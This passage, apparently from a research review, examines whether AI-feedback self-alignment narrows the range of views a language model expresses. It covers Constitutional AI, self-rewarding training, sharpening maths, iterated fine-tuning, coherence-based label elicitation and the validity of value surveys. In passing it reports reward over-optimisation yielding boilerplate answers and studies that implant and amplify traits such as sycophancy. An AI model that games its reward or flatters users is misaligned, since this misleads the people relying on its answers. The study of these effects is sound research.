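When people rate a model's answers, they can reward a view that the model rarely expresses. A model that rates its own answers gets this correction only through whatever instructions people wrote beforehand. Self-alignment could therefore strengthen a model's existing leanings. This isn't inevitable, because a model that usually argues for one view might still rate a good case for another just as highly.

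### Where people come into it

Constitutional AI is the best known of the early methods. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used it to train a harmless assistant without asking people which answers were harmful. They gave a model that human feedback had already made helpful prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. They told it to criticise each answer using a randomly drawn written principle, and then to rewrite the answer. After four rounds, they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote pairs of answers and a language model picked the less harmful one, again using a random principle. The rest was ordinary RLHF, with a reward model trained on these picks and on people's judgements of helpfulness.

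Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, used no comparisons. A base model, LLaMA-65B, wrote its own prompts and answered them with 16 principles and five worked examples in its context. In the examples, an assistant works out which principles apply before it answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the base model on its own answers with the principles removed, so that it would follow them unprompted. A last step trained it to give longer answers. One principle was to provide "balanced & informative perspectives", so breadth was at least a stated aim. But the researchers had brainstormed the principles themselves, and the base model's knowledge determined which perspectives a balanced answer contained.

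In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran the loop repeatedly. Their model, based on Llama 2 70B, wrote four answers to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5. They then used direct preference optimization to train it to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, and the resulting model wrote and scored the data for the next round. The scoring instructions reward relevance, completeness, usefulness, clarity and expertise. They don't mention the range of views, and the fifth point goes only to answers "without extraneous information", which could count against an extra perspective.

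| | What people supplied | What models supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | 16 principles for each stage, 42,496 provocative prompts, 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness | 140,335 more provocative prompts, all the revisions, 182,831 comparisons of harmlessness |
| Principle-driven self-alignment | 195 seed prompts, 16 principles, 5 worked examples | All the other prompts and all the answers |
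| Self-rewarding | 3,200 example answers, plus rankings that screened 1,630 example judgements | The later prompts, answers and scores, which yielded 10,906 preference pairs |

People also had an indirect influence. The new prompts for the self-rewarding model came from Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained with human feedback.

These recipes are dated, but developers still use parts of them. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a later version of self-rewarding in which the model also judges its own judgements. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), AI feedback has spread from labelling preferences to evaluating models and to rubric-based rewards, in which a judge model scores an answer against a list of criteria. Claude's ranking of possible responses under Anthropic's constitution is also a form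 of AI feedback. Developers still use human feedback too, and in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls RLHF the dominant method. A current assistant therefore probably learns from a mixture of human and AI feedback, which makes it harder to tell how supervising its own training affects it.

### How a model's own reward can narrow it

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the simplest possible self-reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives to an answer. They call the result "sharpening". At the optimum of reward training, where $\beta$ again grows as the penalty for leaving the base model weakens, this reward gives

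$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,\exp(\beta \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y)) = \pi_{\text{base}}(y)^{1+\beta}.$$

The power is always above 1, so the most likely answer gains probability and the least likely one loses it. Suppose a model takes three stances on a question 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the time, and $\beta = 1$. Squaring the probabilities gives 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01. Dividing each by their total, 0.46, gives about 78, 20 and 2 per cent.

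What a second round does depends on which parts of the process the developer updates. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse a version in which the latest model supplies the reward and also serves as the reference model, the one that the penalty keeps training close to. That squares the probabilities again:

| What the second round updates | Start | After one round | After two rounds |
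|---|---|---|---|
| Reward and reference model | 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | 94/6/0.1 |
| Reward only | 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | 89/11/0.4 |
| Neither | 60/30/10 | 78/20/2 | 78/20/2 |

The reference model also determines whether the narrowing stops. Suppose $\beta = 0.5$ and the developer updates only the reward. The power rises from 1.5 and levels off at 2, so the split never becomes more uneven than 78/20/2. If the developer also updates the reference model, the power grows by half every round and passes 57 after ten rounds, when the two smaller views have practically vanished.

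Huang and colleagues also analyse a cruder method, which samples several answers and fine-tunes the model on the most likely one. This can narrow a model much faster. With four samples, the method picks the leading view whenever any sample expresses it, which happens 97 per cent of the time. It picks the 10 per cent view only when all four samples express it, which happens one time in 10,000.

Sharpening is useful when a question has a right answer. Huang and colleagues found that one model's correct solutions to mathematics problems tended to be likelier than its incorrect ones, and that choosing the likeliest of 50 samples often raised accuracy across seven models and six tasks. A contested question has no correct answer for likelihood to track. Huang and colleagues also point out that self-training can't create information the model lacks, so it can't add a view that is missing from the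 model altogether.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated rounds of self-rewarding training make a model more internally consistent, even when it starts badly. The paper treats a model as failing if its most likely answer has a probability of one half or less, so a model that divides its answers 45/35/20 among three reasonable positions fails.

### When the split stays the same

Now suppose the judge gives every reasonable view the same reward, $c$. The factor $\exp(\beta c)$ then multiplies all of them equally and cancels out, so for any two reasonable answers $y$ and $y'$,

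$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi(y')} = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y')}.$$

A model that judges its own answers can still penalise bad ones. If 48, 24 and 8 per cent of a base model's answers express three different views and the other 20 per cent are nonsense, training can remove the nonsense and leave a 60/30/10 split, which keeps the views in the same proportions. Further rounds don't change the split. Self-supervision therefore causes narrowing only if the judge favours the more common views.

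But even a slight tilt narrows the model if the rounds continue. If the reward is only a tenth of the log-probability, with $\beta = 1$, one round turns 60/30/10 into 62/29/9, a change hardly anyone would notice. Ten rounds that update both the reward and the reference model turn it into 85/14/1.

In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama judges compared summaries by different models and preferred Llama's own, with scores of 0.258 and 0.238 on a scale where 0 means no preference. Fine-tuning on human-written data reduced this preference more than fine-tuning on model-written data did. The preference was for Llama's style of summary, so it doesn't show that a judge would also favor its own most frequent opinion.

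The derivation also treats each stance as a single answer, although a model can word the same stance in many ways. Applied to whole texts, the log-probability reward favours predictable wording, which may not belong to the most common view. Suppose a model expresses its 60 per cent view in 60 equally likely wordings and its 30 per cent view in 30, but always expresses its 10 per cent view in the same sentence. Each of the first 90 wordings has a probability of 0.01, while the single sentence has 0.10. After squaring, the 10 per cent view accounts for 53 per cent of the answers. The model could therefore narrow towards the view it words most predictably, even if that view is the least common.

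In Constitutional AI, Bai and colleagues report that models trained for too long responded to most hostile prompts with boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". They blamed over-optimisation of the reward model, which is a different cause from rewarding likelihood directly.

"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" also found that when the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its preferences came out close to 0 or 100 per cent, and training on them produced more extreme responses. Limiting every preference to between 40 and 60 per cent reduced the judge's influence and worked better. The formula suggests that this is because near-certain preferences change the trained model much more. In the usual model of preferences, a 99 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 4.6, which multiplies the odds between two answers by 99 when $\beta = 1$. A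 60 per cent preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

Narrowing can also begin when the candidate answers are sampled, before any judging. Yuan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely words likelier, and with a cutoff that keeps only the most likely words that together make up 90 per cent of the probability. If a single word settled the stance, the temperature would turn a 60/30/10 split between three stances into about 69/26/5. The first two would then make up more than 90 per cent, so the cutoff would remove the third, and even a judge with no preference could not choose it.

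### What happens over repeated rounds

In 2007, the psychologists Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish proved that if learners reason by Bayes' rule and each learns from the previous one's output, they end up reproducing the assumptions they all started with, whatever the first learner saw. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, apply this to language models, building on a 2024 proof that self-training can strengthen a model's built-in biases in every round. They trained LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B for ten generations, training each generation on 50,000 passages written by the previous one. Rare forms disappeared before common ones, as the theory predicts.

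If opinions behave like grammar, minority views would disappear first. But under the theorem, the chain converges on the learner's starting assumptions, which could be broad. The theorem gives more reason to expect a model to drift away from the human split of opinion than to settle on one view. Guo and colleagues also found that keeping the 70 per cent of passages that a separate model scored highest preserved the systematic link between form and meaning in the language, while keeping a random 70 per cent did not.

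Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study training that samples a group of answers and rewards those that agree with the majority, which lets a model practise on problems without an answer key. Without enough "exploration", meaning any pressure to keep answers spread out, the model collapses to whichever answer was most common at the start. They derive exactly how much exploration prevents this in a simplified mathematical model, and their experiments with small Qwen models on multiple-choice questions and mathematics largely agree with that result.

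In one version of their mathematics, the reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, and exploration pulls the model towards giving all answers equally often. With three answers and an exploration strength of 0.3, almost every starting distribution with a clear leader ends at about 72/14/14. A model that begins at 60/30/10 therefore keeps both minority answers but ends up giving them equally often, though one began three times as common as the other. When the answers express values, exploration can keep a view from disappearing without making its frequency match the share of people who hold it, because exploration treats all answers alike. No one has tested this on contested questions, and a developer could reasonably avoid majority rewards there.

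Evidence on social bias is mixed. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a half-billion-parameter model on professional biographies it had written itself, and scored the gap between men and women in how reliably it identified a person's occupation. When the model wrote the biographies by continuing the opening words of real ones, the gap score rose from 13.2 to 19.4 over five rounds. When it wrote new biographies from a few examples, the score rose to 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5. By then, the model did about as well as guessing on a general knowledge test, so the smaller gap may just reflect the model getting worse overall.

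The main evidence against a general law of amplification comes from Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. ("Idempotent" means that repeating an operation changes nothing further.) They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism or pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini rated the trait's strength out of 100. A run counted as amplification if, in the fourth round or later, the score was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait.

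In supervised training, the traits mostly stayed the same or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs that trained on model-written documents amplified the trait. Amplification could also depend on small changes in the setup. With chat answers, the optimistic trait grew when the researchers introduced it with 24 examples but died out when they used 26. Models whose traits grew tended to become incoherent, and one ended up answering mostly in emojis.

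Preference training gave a different result. In each round, the researchers marked the previous model's answers as better than the original model's. When training continued from the latest model, two of the traits grew reliably, sometimes to an extreme. When every round restarted from the original model, they mostly didn't, and in the one exception growth stopped after the second round. This resembles the sharpening formula, in which a moving reference model allows unlimited narrowing and a fixed one can restrain it. The resemblance is only suggestive, since the researchers used no judge and always marked the newer model's answers as better.

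Yuan and colleagues' method belongs to the riskier of these two groups because it also continues preference training from the latest model. However, their judge chose among answers by the same model and didn't systematically prefer newer ones, and they ran only two rounds of preference training. The supervised runs normally restarted from the original model each time, so they are weaker evidence about supervised training that carries its weights forward.

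A trait score is also a poor measure of the range of views a model expresses. A model that scores 50 for pessimism on average might give mildly pessimistic answers every time, or be very pessimistic half the time and cheerful the other half. If it moves from the second pattern to the first, its average stays at 50 while two distinct outlooks disappear. In the preference runs, the text at first became less predictable as the trait grew, so the model would have appeared to be broadening on a measure of variation in wording.

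### Studies that come close to the right comparison

No study seems to have measured Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism before and after self-alignment and compared the results with those from training the same base model on human feedback, though a few come close.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) directly compared models trained on AI feedback and human feedback. Raters preferred the AI-feedback model's answers 50 per cent of the time for summaries and 52 per cent for helpful dialogue. Its answers were harmless 88 per cent of the time, against 76 per cent for the human-feedback model. These measures would not show whether one model leaves out more views, since raters can like two models equally even when one does.

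In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) had models simulate many different people and answer questions such as which colour goes with a given word. They asked for each colour twice so they could separate differences between simulated people from one simulated person's inconsistency. None of the ten models was as diverse as real people, and the models with preference training were generally less diverse than their counterparts without it. The preference training used AI feedback in four of the five pairs and human feedback in the other.

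That set offers an uncontrolled version of the missing comparison, with one human-feedback model and one AI-feedback model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers compared the human-feedback model with the plain base model, but compared the AI-feedback model with a version that had already been fine-tuned. The two models were also trained with different algorithms, and the test measured colour associations rather than opinions. Murthy and colleagues say it is unknown whether synthetic preferences make the loss of diversity worse. The human-labelled and model-labelled datasets that Bhatia and colleagues used also differ in more than who labelled them.

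*Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2024) measured a form of pluralism before and after a model trained on its own answers, and found a small improvement. The study had Llama 3 8B generate roughly 13,000 questions modelled on the World Values Survey. The model answered each one without a cultural label and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The study kept only the questions on which the label changed the answer, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting 62,127 culture-specific answers. When the model was then asked to answer as someone from a given country, its average match with that country's most common answers rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100, or to 68.0 in a variant where it was told to consider how cultures relate to each other.

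The match improved for 14 of the 18 countries and fell for Germany, China, Ethiopia and New Zealand. A gain of one or two points is modest. The score also uses only each country's most common answer, so it can't show whether disagreement within the country survived. Selecting the answers that a label changes might also teach a model to exaggerate differences. Still, the result shows that self-training can strengthen views that the model doesn't express by default, if the developer selects for them. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes a newer method that also aims at steerability.

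Human feedback can also be the narrower source. Anthropic's earlier assistants, which learned about harm from human raters, often refused to discuss controversial questions because the raters had rewarded evasive answers. The model trained with Constitutional AI was almost never evasive. Since a refusal contains no views, AI feedback may well have increased the range of views in these answers, but Bai and colleagues didn't count the views. Part of the difference came from the instructions to raters, which a developer could change while still using human raters.

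### The experiment that would settle it

A good test would start every version from the same base model and the same small set of human-written examples. The model would write pairs of answers to contested questions, and the researchers would make three copies of the data that differ only in how the better answer is chosen. A representative panel of people would choose in the first copy, the model itself would choose in the second by following written principles, and a coin flip would choose in the third. The coin flip favors no view, so any narrowing in the model trained on its choices must come from the sampling or the training procedure.

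The researchers would need to train each version with the same algorithm and number of comparisons. They should also compare versions at equal distances from the base model, because a confident judge may move a model further in the same number of steps. They would repeat the process for perhaps five rounds, carrying the weights forward in one set of runs and restarting from the original model in another. The panel would have to judge new answers every round, which is probably the main expense.

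Before training and after each round, people with different views would rate how well single answers represent them. The researchers would also sample many answers to compare with a poll, and ask for particular perspectives to see whether the model could still express them. The controlled mixtures that Liu and colleagues built could give models a known starting split. Testing default answers and requested perspectives at many points in training, as Dierking and colleagues did, would show whether one deteriorates before the other.

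If the self-judged version narrowed more than the human-judged one, the source of feedback would explain the difference. If both narrowed equally and the coin-flip version didn't, the cause would be learning from one pooled preference, whoever supplied it. The result could also depend on the measure. For example, self-judging might produce answers that cover more views but vary less from one sample to the next.

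Researchers could first run a smaller test that needs far fewer people. They would collect answers that argue for different views equally well, have the model score them, and check whether the scores rise with how often the model takes each stance by default. If the score rises by $\kappa$ for each unit of log-probability, one round of training raises the stance probabilities to the power $1 + \beta\kappa$. A $\kappa$ near zero would mean that the model's scoring doesn't favour the views it already expresses most often. If $\kappa$ is clearly positive, a developer could use it to estimate how many rounds it would take to lose a given minority view.

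## How much human input does a self-aligned model need to represent different groups?

A base model has learned from text by and about people in most countries, including many arguments about religion, politics and family life. If it has picked up what different groups tend to think, a developer may need very few human labels to draw that knowledge out. Some evidence supports this. Assistants can estimate opinion poll results fairly well, and a little extra training restores much of the range of views that ordinary post-training hides. But this evidence doesn't show which groups a model knows well enough that developers don't need to ask them.

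### Finding labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed a way to get labels from a base model without giving it any answers. They call it Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). The researchers supply a list of claims, and the algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of claims $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

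$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)) - I(D).$$

The sum measures how predictable the labels are, $I(D)$ counts contradictions between them, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose the four claims are about what most people in a country think: that religion is very important, that it isn't, that children should obey their parents, and that children should decide for themselves. If the model associates religion with obedience, it might give each label a probability of 0.8 when the labels follow that pattern and 0.3 when they break it. The sums of the log probabilities are then $4\ln 0.8 = -0.9$ and $4\ln 0.3 = -4.8$, so the algorithm ranks the labels that follow the pattern higher.

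Thousands of claims have too many possible combinations of labels to try them all, so ICM uses simulated annealing, a search method that accepts some bad changes early on. It starts with about eight random labels. At each step it picks a claim, gives it the label the model rates most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, ICM keeps the change. If the score falls by an amount $d$, ICM keeps the change with probability $\exp(-d/T)$, where the "temperature" $T$ drops during the search. A change that lowers the score by 5 points is kept 61 per cent of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1. This lets the search recover from early mistakes and then settle on a set of labels.

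The check for contradictions matters because labels are easy for a model to predict when they are all the same. When Wen and colleagues removed the check on a task comparing pairs of answers, the search almost always gave every claim the same label.

With the check in place, the method worked well on several ordinary tasks. Llama models fine-tuned on ICM's labels recognised common misconceptions with 90.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.0 per cent for models trained on the correct labels. They picked the more helpful and harmless of two answers with 68.0 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.5 per cent for models trained on crowd workers' labels.

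ICM did no better than guessing on a task that Wen and colleagues designed to defeat it. They imagined a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, and asked the model only which poem was better. The preference is simple and consistent, but nothing in the task description would lead a model to it. Naming a group gives a model more information, although how much more depends on what the training text contains about that group. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this limit, proving that this kind of self-improvement succeeds when the pretrained model's predictions already approximate the source of the real data well.

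### Predicting a group's answers from its name

Mahbub, Pei and Feng applied ICM to the values of groups in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B labelled claims about how most people in a group would answer a question. The researchers then gave the post-trained version these labelled claims as examples in its prompt and tested it on held-out questions. They didn't change the model's weights, so the study tests whether such labels are good enough to learn from, but it can't show the narrowing that repeated self-training might cause.

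| | Group's name only | With the model's own labels | With human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 countries (GlobalOpinionQA) | 63.9% | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| Democrats, Republicans and Independents (OpinionQA) | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.0% |
| The same three groups, written answers (OvertonBench, out of 5) | 3.79 | 4.29 | 4.44 |

On a fourth dataset, about the answer styles that different types of user prefer, the model's own labels gave 78.7 per cent and human labels gave 79.2 per cent. The model's labels therefore did about as well as human ones. The half-point lead on GlobalOpinionQA means little, because accuracy ranged from 65.8 to 79.1 per cent across the four parts of that test.

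In the OvertonBench test, the score for Republicans rose most, from 2.80 to 3.88, while the score for Democrats started at 4.75 and barely changed. A judge model gave these scores, so the results don't show whether Republicans themselves would feel better represented. The claims in this test were about answers that other models had written, so the search could not select a view that none of those models had expressed. Even where the method needs no human labels, people must still choose the groups and write the survey questions.

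The model's labels for the countries worked as well as the survey's, although about a fifth of the model's were wrong and the survey's were right by definition. Mahbub and colleagues tested whether coherence was the reason. They randomly changed the model's labels so that the share of correct ones stayed the same but the labels were harder to predict from one another. Accuracy on GlobalOpinionQA fell from 71.7 to 67.0 per cent. (The paper's text puts the gap at about eight points, but the results it lists for the four parts of the test give 4.7.) Across six models and four datasets, the scrambled labels did worse in 23 of 24 comparisons.

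This is good evidence that random mistakes do more harm than mistakes that follow a pattern, but weaker evidence that a coherent picture of a group is accurate. Stereotypes are very coherent, because each part predicts the rest. If most people in the imaginary country are religious but think children should decide for themselves, ICM scores the wrong labels higher. The study didn't check whether the model's mistakes tended to match stereotypes, which would be easy to do with the same data.

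### Where the method failed

Accuracy rose on average, but the results differed widely between groups. It rose substantially for Turkey and Jordan, showed no significant gain for Nigeria and Russia, and fell for Brazil. It also rose for Democrats and Republicans but not for Independents.

Mahbub and colleagues suggest that the method does worst for groups that are underrepresented in pretraining data. That is plausible for Nigeria, but it can't be the whole explanation. The three countries with the lowest accuracy under ICM were Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, and English training text contains plenty of British opinion. Independents are also well documented. They may be harder to predict because they have less in common with each other, so their answer to one question does little to predict their answer to the next.

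The size of the model mattered too. On GlobalOpinionQA, only the 70-billion-parameter Llama did as well with its own labels as with human labels, and most of the other models recovered between half and two-thirds of the gain from human labels. On three of the four datasets, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 did worse with its own labels than with no examples at all, so developers can't assume that a method that helps a large model won't harm a small one.

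### Why the most common answer isn't coverage

For the countries and political groups in the surveys, the correct label was always the group's most common answer, so a model could again get full credit while ignoring everyone in the group who answered differently. Mahbub and colleagues also left out questions with five-point scales, so the test doesn't measure how strongly people hold their views.

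Combining the top answers to several questions can produce a set of views that nobody holds. Suppose a country has three equal factions, and its people are polled on three yes-or-no questions. The first faction says yes only to questions 1 and 2, the second only to 1 and 3, and the third only to 2 and 3. Two-thirds of the country says yes to each question, so a model that always answers yes scores 100 per cent for matching the majority, even though nobody in the country would say yes to all three.

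ICM makes this problem harder to avoid because it searches for labels that fit together as if one person had chosen them all. A divided group holds several outlooks that are each coherent but contradict one another. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search from several random starting points and kept only the highest-scoring set of labels. A developer could instead keep several different high-scoring sets and compare them with clusters of real respondents, like the opinion groups OvertonBench finds from people's votes. It is not yet known whether the sets below the top one correspond to real minorities or just to failed searches.

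### Asking people where the model is least certain

Mahbub and colleagues also tested adding a little human input where it helps most. After a first search, they find the question whose label the model can predict least well from the other labels. They supply the group's real answer to that question, hold it fixed, and run the search again. Because the labels depend on each other, one correction can change many of them.

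They tried this on the three countries with the lowest accuracy, using four human labels for each country, one in each part of the test. They compared it with choosing questions at random and with "active learning", which here meant choosing the questions where the model was least sure of its final prediction.

| How the four questions were chosen | Britain | Indonesia | Nigeria |
|---|---|---|---|
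| Labels that fit the others least well | 76% | 61% | 70% |
| Active learning | 72% | 54% | 37% |
| At random | 61% | 54% | 42% |

Nigeria's accuracy rose by about 33 points. The experiment chose the weakest countries after a first run, so a second search was likely to bring some improvement by luck. The version with random questions partly controls for this because it also repeated the search. But the experiment used one fixed random seed and found no significant change in the other ten countries, so the size of Nigeria's gain may not replicate.

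The human labels made the sets of labels more accurate but also less coherent. Some loss of coherence is inevitable when a search has to keep some answers fixed. Still, the most coherent set of labels the model could find for Nigeria was not the most accurate one.

Each of the four labels is a country's most common answer, so finding it takes a poll. If 60 per cent of Nigerians hold a view, one Nigerian chosen at random will give the most common answer 60 per cent of the time. If four people each supplied one label with the same chance of being right, all four labels would be correct only 13 per cent of the time. A random panel of 25 would identify the majority view on one question about 85 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent. The method therefore reduces the number of questions a developer has to ask much more than the number of people who have to answer them.

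A model may be uncertain about a group's answer because it has little information about the group or because the group is divided. If the group is divided, recording a single answer removes a disagreement that the model's uncertainty had, in a sense, reflected. For these questions, it would be safer to record the full split of answers, which the same poll would provide.

### Asking the public for principles

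People may also want a say in how a model behaves, and predicting their opinions doesn't give them one. Coyne distinguishes annotators who provide evidence about what a community believes from annotators who have some authority to decide what a system should do. A model that accurately predicts a group's answers can replace some of this evidence but not the annotators' authority. In self-alignment, people can exercise that authority most directly by writing the principles the model applies to its own answers.

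Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, used a version of Polis to let 1,002 American adults vote on rules for a chatbot and add their own. The sample was balanced by age, gender, income and region, but included only people who had recently read about and discussed generative AI, because earlier trials without this filter had produced a lot of unusable data. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive statements and rules that training couldn't implement, which left 275 statements.

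The votes divided participants into two opinion groups. To choose among the statements, the researchers multiplied the share of each group that agreed:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

They took statements from the top of this ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's existing constitution, which put the cutoff at 0.723. A statement that 86 per cent of each group supports scores 0.74 and is included. A statement supported by 95 per cent of one group and 70 per cent of the other scores 0.67 and is excluded, even if the first group is twice as large and 87 per cent of all participants therefore agree with it.

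This rule stops a majority from imposing a principle that the other group dislikes, but it also removes the principles on which the groups disagree. Two of the statements left out of the final constitution because they missed the cutoff express recognisable political outlooks. One puts the common good ahead of individual preferences, and the other puts individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. The median statement scored 0.70, so participants agreed on a lot. But most people can endorse honesty and kindness without agreeing on what a model should do when the two conflict, and the researchers left such trade-offs to the model.

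About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more weight on objectivity and accessibility for disabled people, and one principle favoured answers that reflect all sides of a situation. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test and did as well as the other model at mathematics and general knowledge.

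On OpinionQA, however, letting a representative sample write the rules did not make the model's opinions more representative. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang, Liao and colleagues believe this happened because the public model more often declined to give an opinion, although it did explain why the moon landing was real when the other model declined to take a view. The participants had asked for impartiality, so they might well approve of a model that keeps out of political disputes. The principle about reflecting all sides might have led the model to cover more views in each answer, but the study didn't measure this.

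### From general rules to particular answers

People who agree on a principle can disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a project that asked people about specific answers rather than general principles. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of up to 20 prompts. All of them could read English, and about a third were in the United States. A reasoning model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

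OpenAI notes that it had already trained the ranker on human preference data, so some of the 80 per cent agreement may come from that training and not from the document. Researchers and an automated process turned the largest disagreements into proposed changes, and staff adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. OpenAI didn't check the final proposals with the participants. It also focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement among them for later work.

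The same participants had written and rated criteria for a good response to each prompt. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 of these criteria for 986 prompts, in two versions. The full version keeps conflicting criteria, while the core version keeps at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, the full version includes both a request for arguments on each side and a request for a clear, one-sided stance, but the core version keeps only the first.

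To test both versions, Hitzig and colleagues had 982 people rank new responses to 140 of the prompts. Each version predicted slightly over 60 per cent of individual choices between two responses. When the researchers combined everyone's rankings, the full version ordered 75 per cent of pairs the same way as the crowd, and the core version 76 per cent. Removing the conflicting criteria barely changed these scores, so a developer who relied on them would see no reason to keep the dissenting requests. Recruiting more people would not solve this, because the participants had already made those requests and the researchers dropped them later to get a compatible set.

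## Do the scores reflect values or the way the test was built?

Measurement validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users think it measures. A valid test must be consistent, but a consistent test can still be wrong, like a bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high. If a scale gives a different reading every time, it is right only by luck. A test of a model's values therefore has to give stable results before it is useful to ask whether they are correct.

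Nobody can measure a value directly, so the other checks are indirect. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two standard checks from the social sciences: tests of the same thing should give similar results, and they should agree with each other more than with tests of something else. A test should also predict how a model behaves outside the test. If it relies on people's ratings, the raters need to have had an opinion to report.

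### Wording, order and forced choice

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave an early warning about stability in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*. On the Political Compass Test, people agree or disagree with 62 propositions, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people", with no neutral option. They found 12 earlier papers that had used the test on language models, ten of which pressed the models to pick an option. Without that pressure, even the most compliant of ten models failed to pick an option about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. Of 100 such invalid answers they sampled, 63 argued both sides. A test that rules out such answers can't measure Overton pluralism, which calls for roughly that kind of answer.

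The researchers then forced two models to choose an answer while varying the question slightly, for example by asking for a "view" instead of an "opinion". Both models always scored as left-wing and libertarian, but their positions moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral 7B on 14.

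When the models instead wrote something longer, such as a blog post with a clear stance, GPT-3.5's usual answer changed on 19 propositions and Mistral's on 23. Every change was from agreement to disagreement. Random noise would have produced some changes in the other direction, so one of the formats probably pushed the models towards a particular answer.

Other evidence suggests that models tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire states. A good questionnaire includes opposite statements, such as "I enjoy parties" and "I avoid parties", and people who agree with one usually disagree with the other. *GYROval* (2026) describes a study of 56 models and 29 questionnaires in which models that agreed with one kind of statement tended to agree with the opposite kind too. Such answering habits explained 81 to 90 per cent of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9 to 16 per cent in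 people's.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, compared the effect of question format with differences between countries. They gave five models 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered, and either reversed the options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, and the format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. Reversing the options could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble. The result is weaker evidence on whether models differ from people in general, because national averages can be close together even when individuals disagree widely.

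Indirect tests had the same problem. The researchers asked the models to judge 600 pairs of job application letters that expressed opposite cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before they gave a rating had a large effect on their ratings of letters about long-term thinking (0.77 on the study's measure) and almost none on their ratings of letters about hierarchy (0.015).

The researchers also re-examined a claim that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. A ranking appeared when GPT-4o had to favour one of two countries, but when they added a "no preference" option, it chose that every time. This is good evidence against a strong, settled ranking. But "no preference" may be a trained response to a sensitive question, and a slight preference could still matter in a system that has to choose how to allocate something.

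### What survives a change of format

More recent work separates the findings that depend on format from those that don't. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from international values surveys to 12 models in 30 wordings. For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

$$\text{NSR} = \frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}} + \sigma_{\text{prompt}}}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}}.$$

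Here $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation of a model's answers across repeats of the same prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is that across wordings, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is that of the different models' average answers. If these are 0.4, 1.1 and 1.2, the ratio is 1.25, so the noise is larger than the differences the question is supposed to detect.

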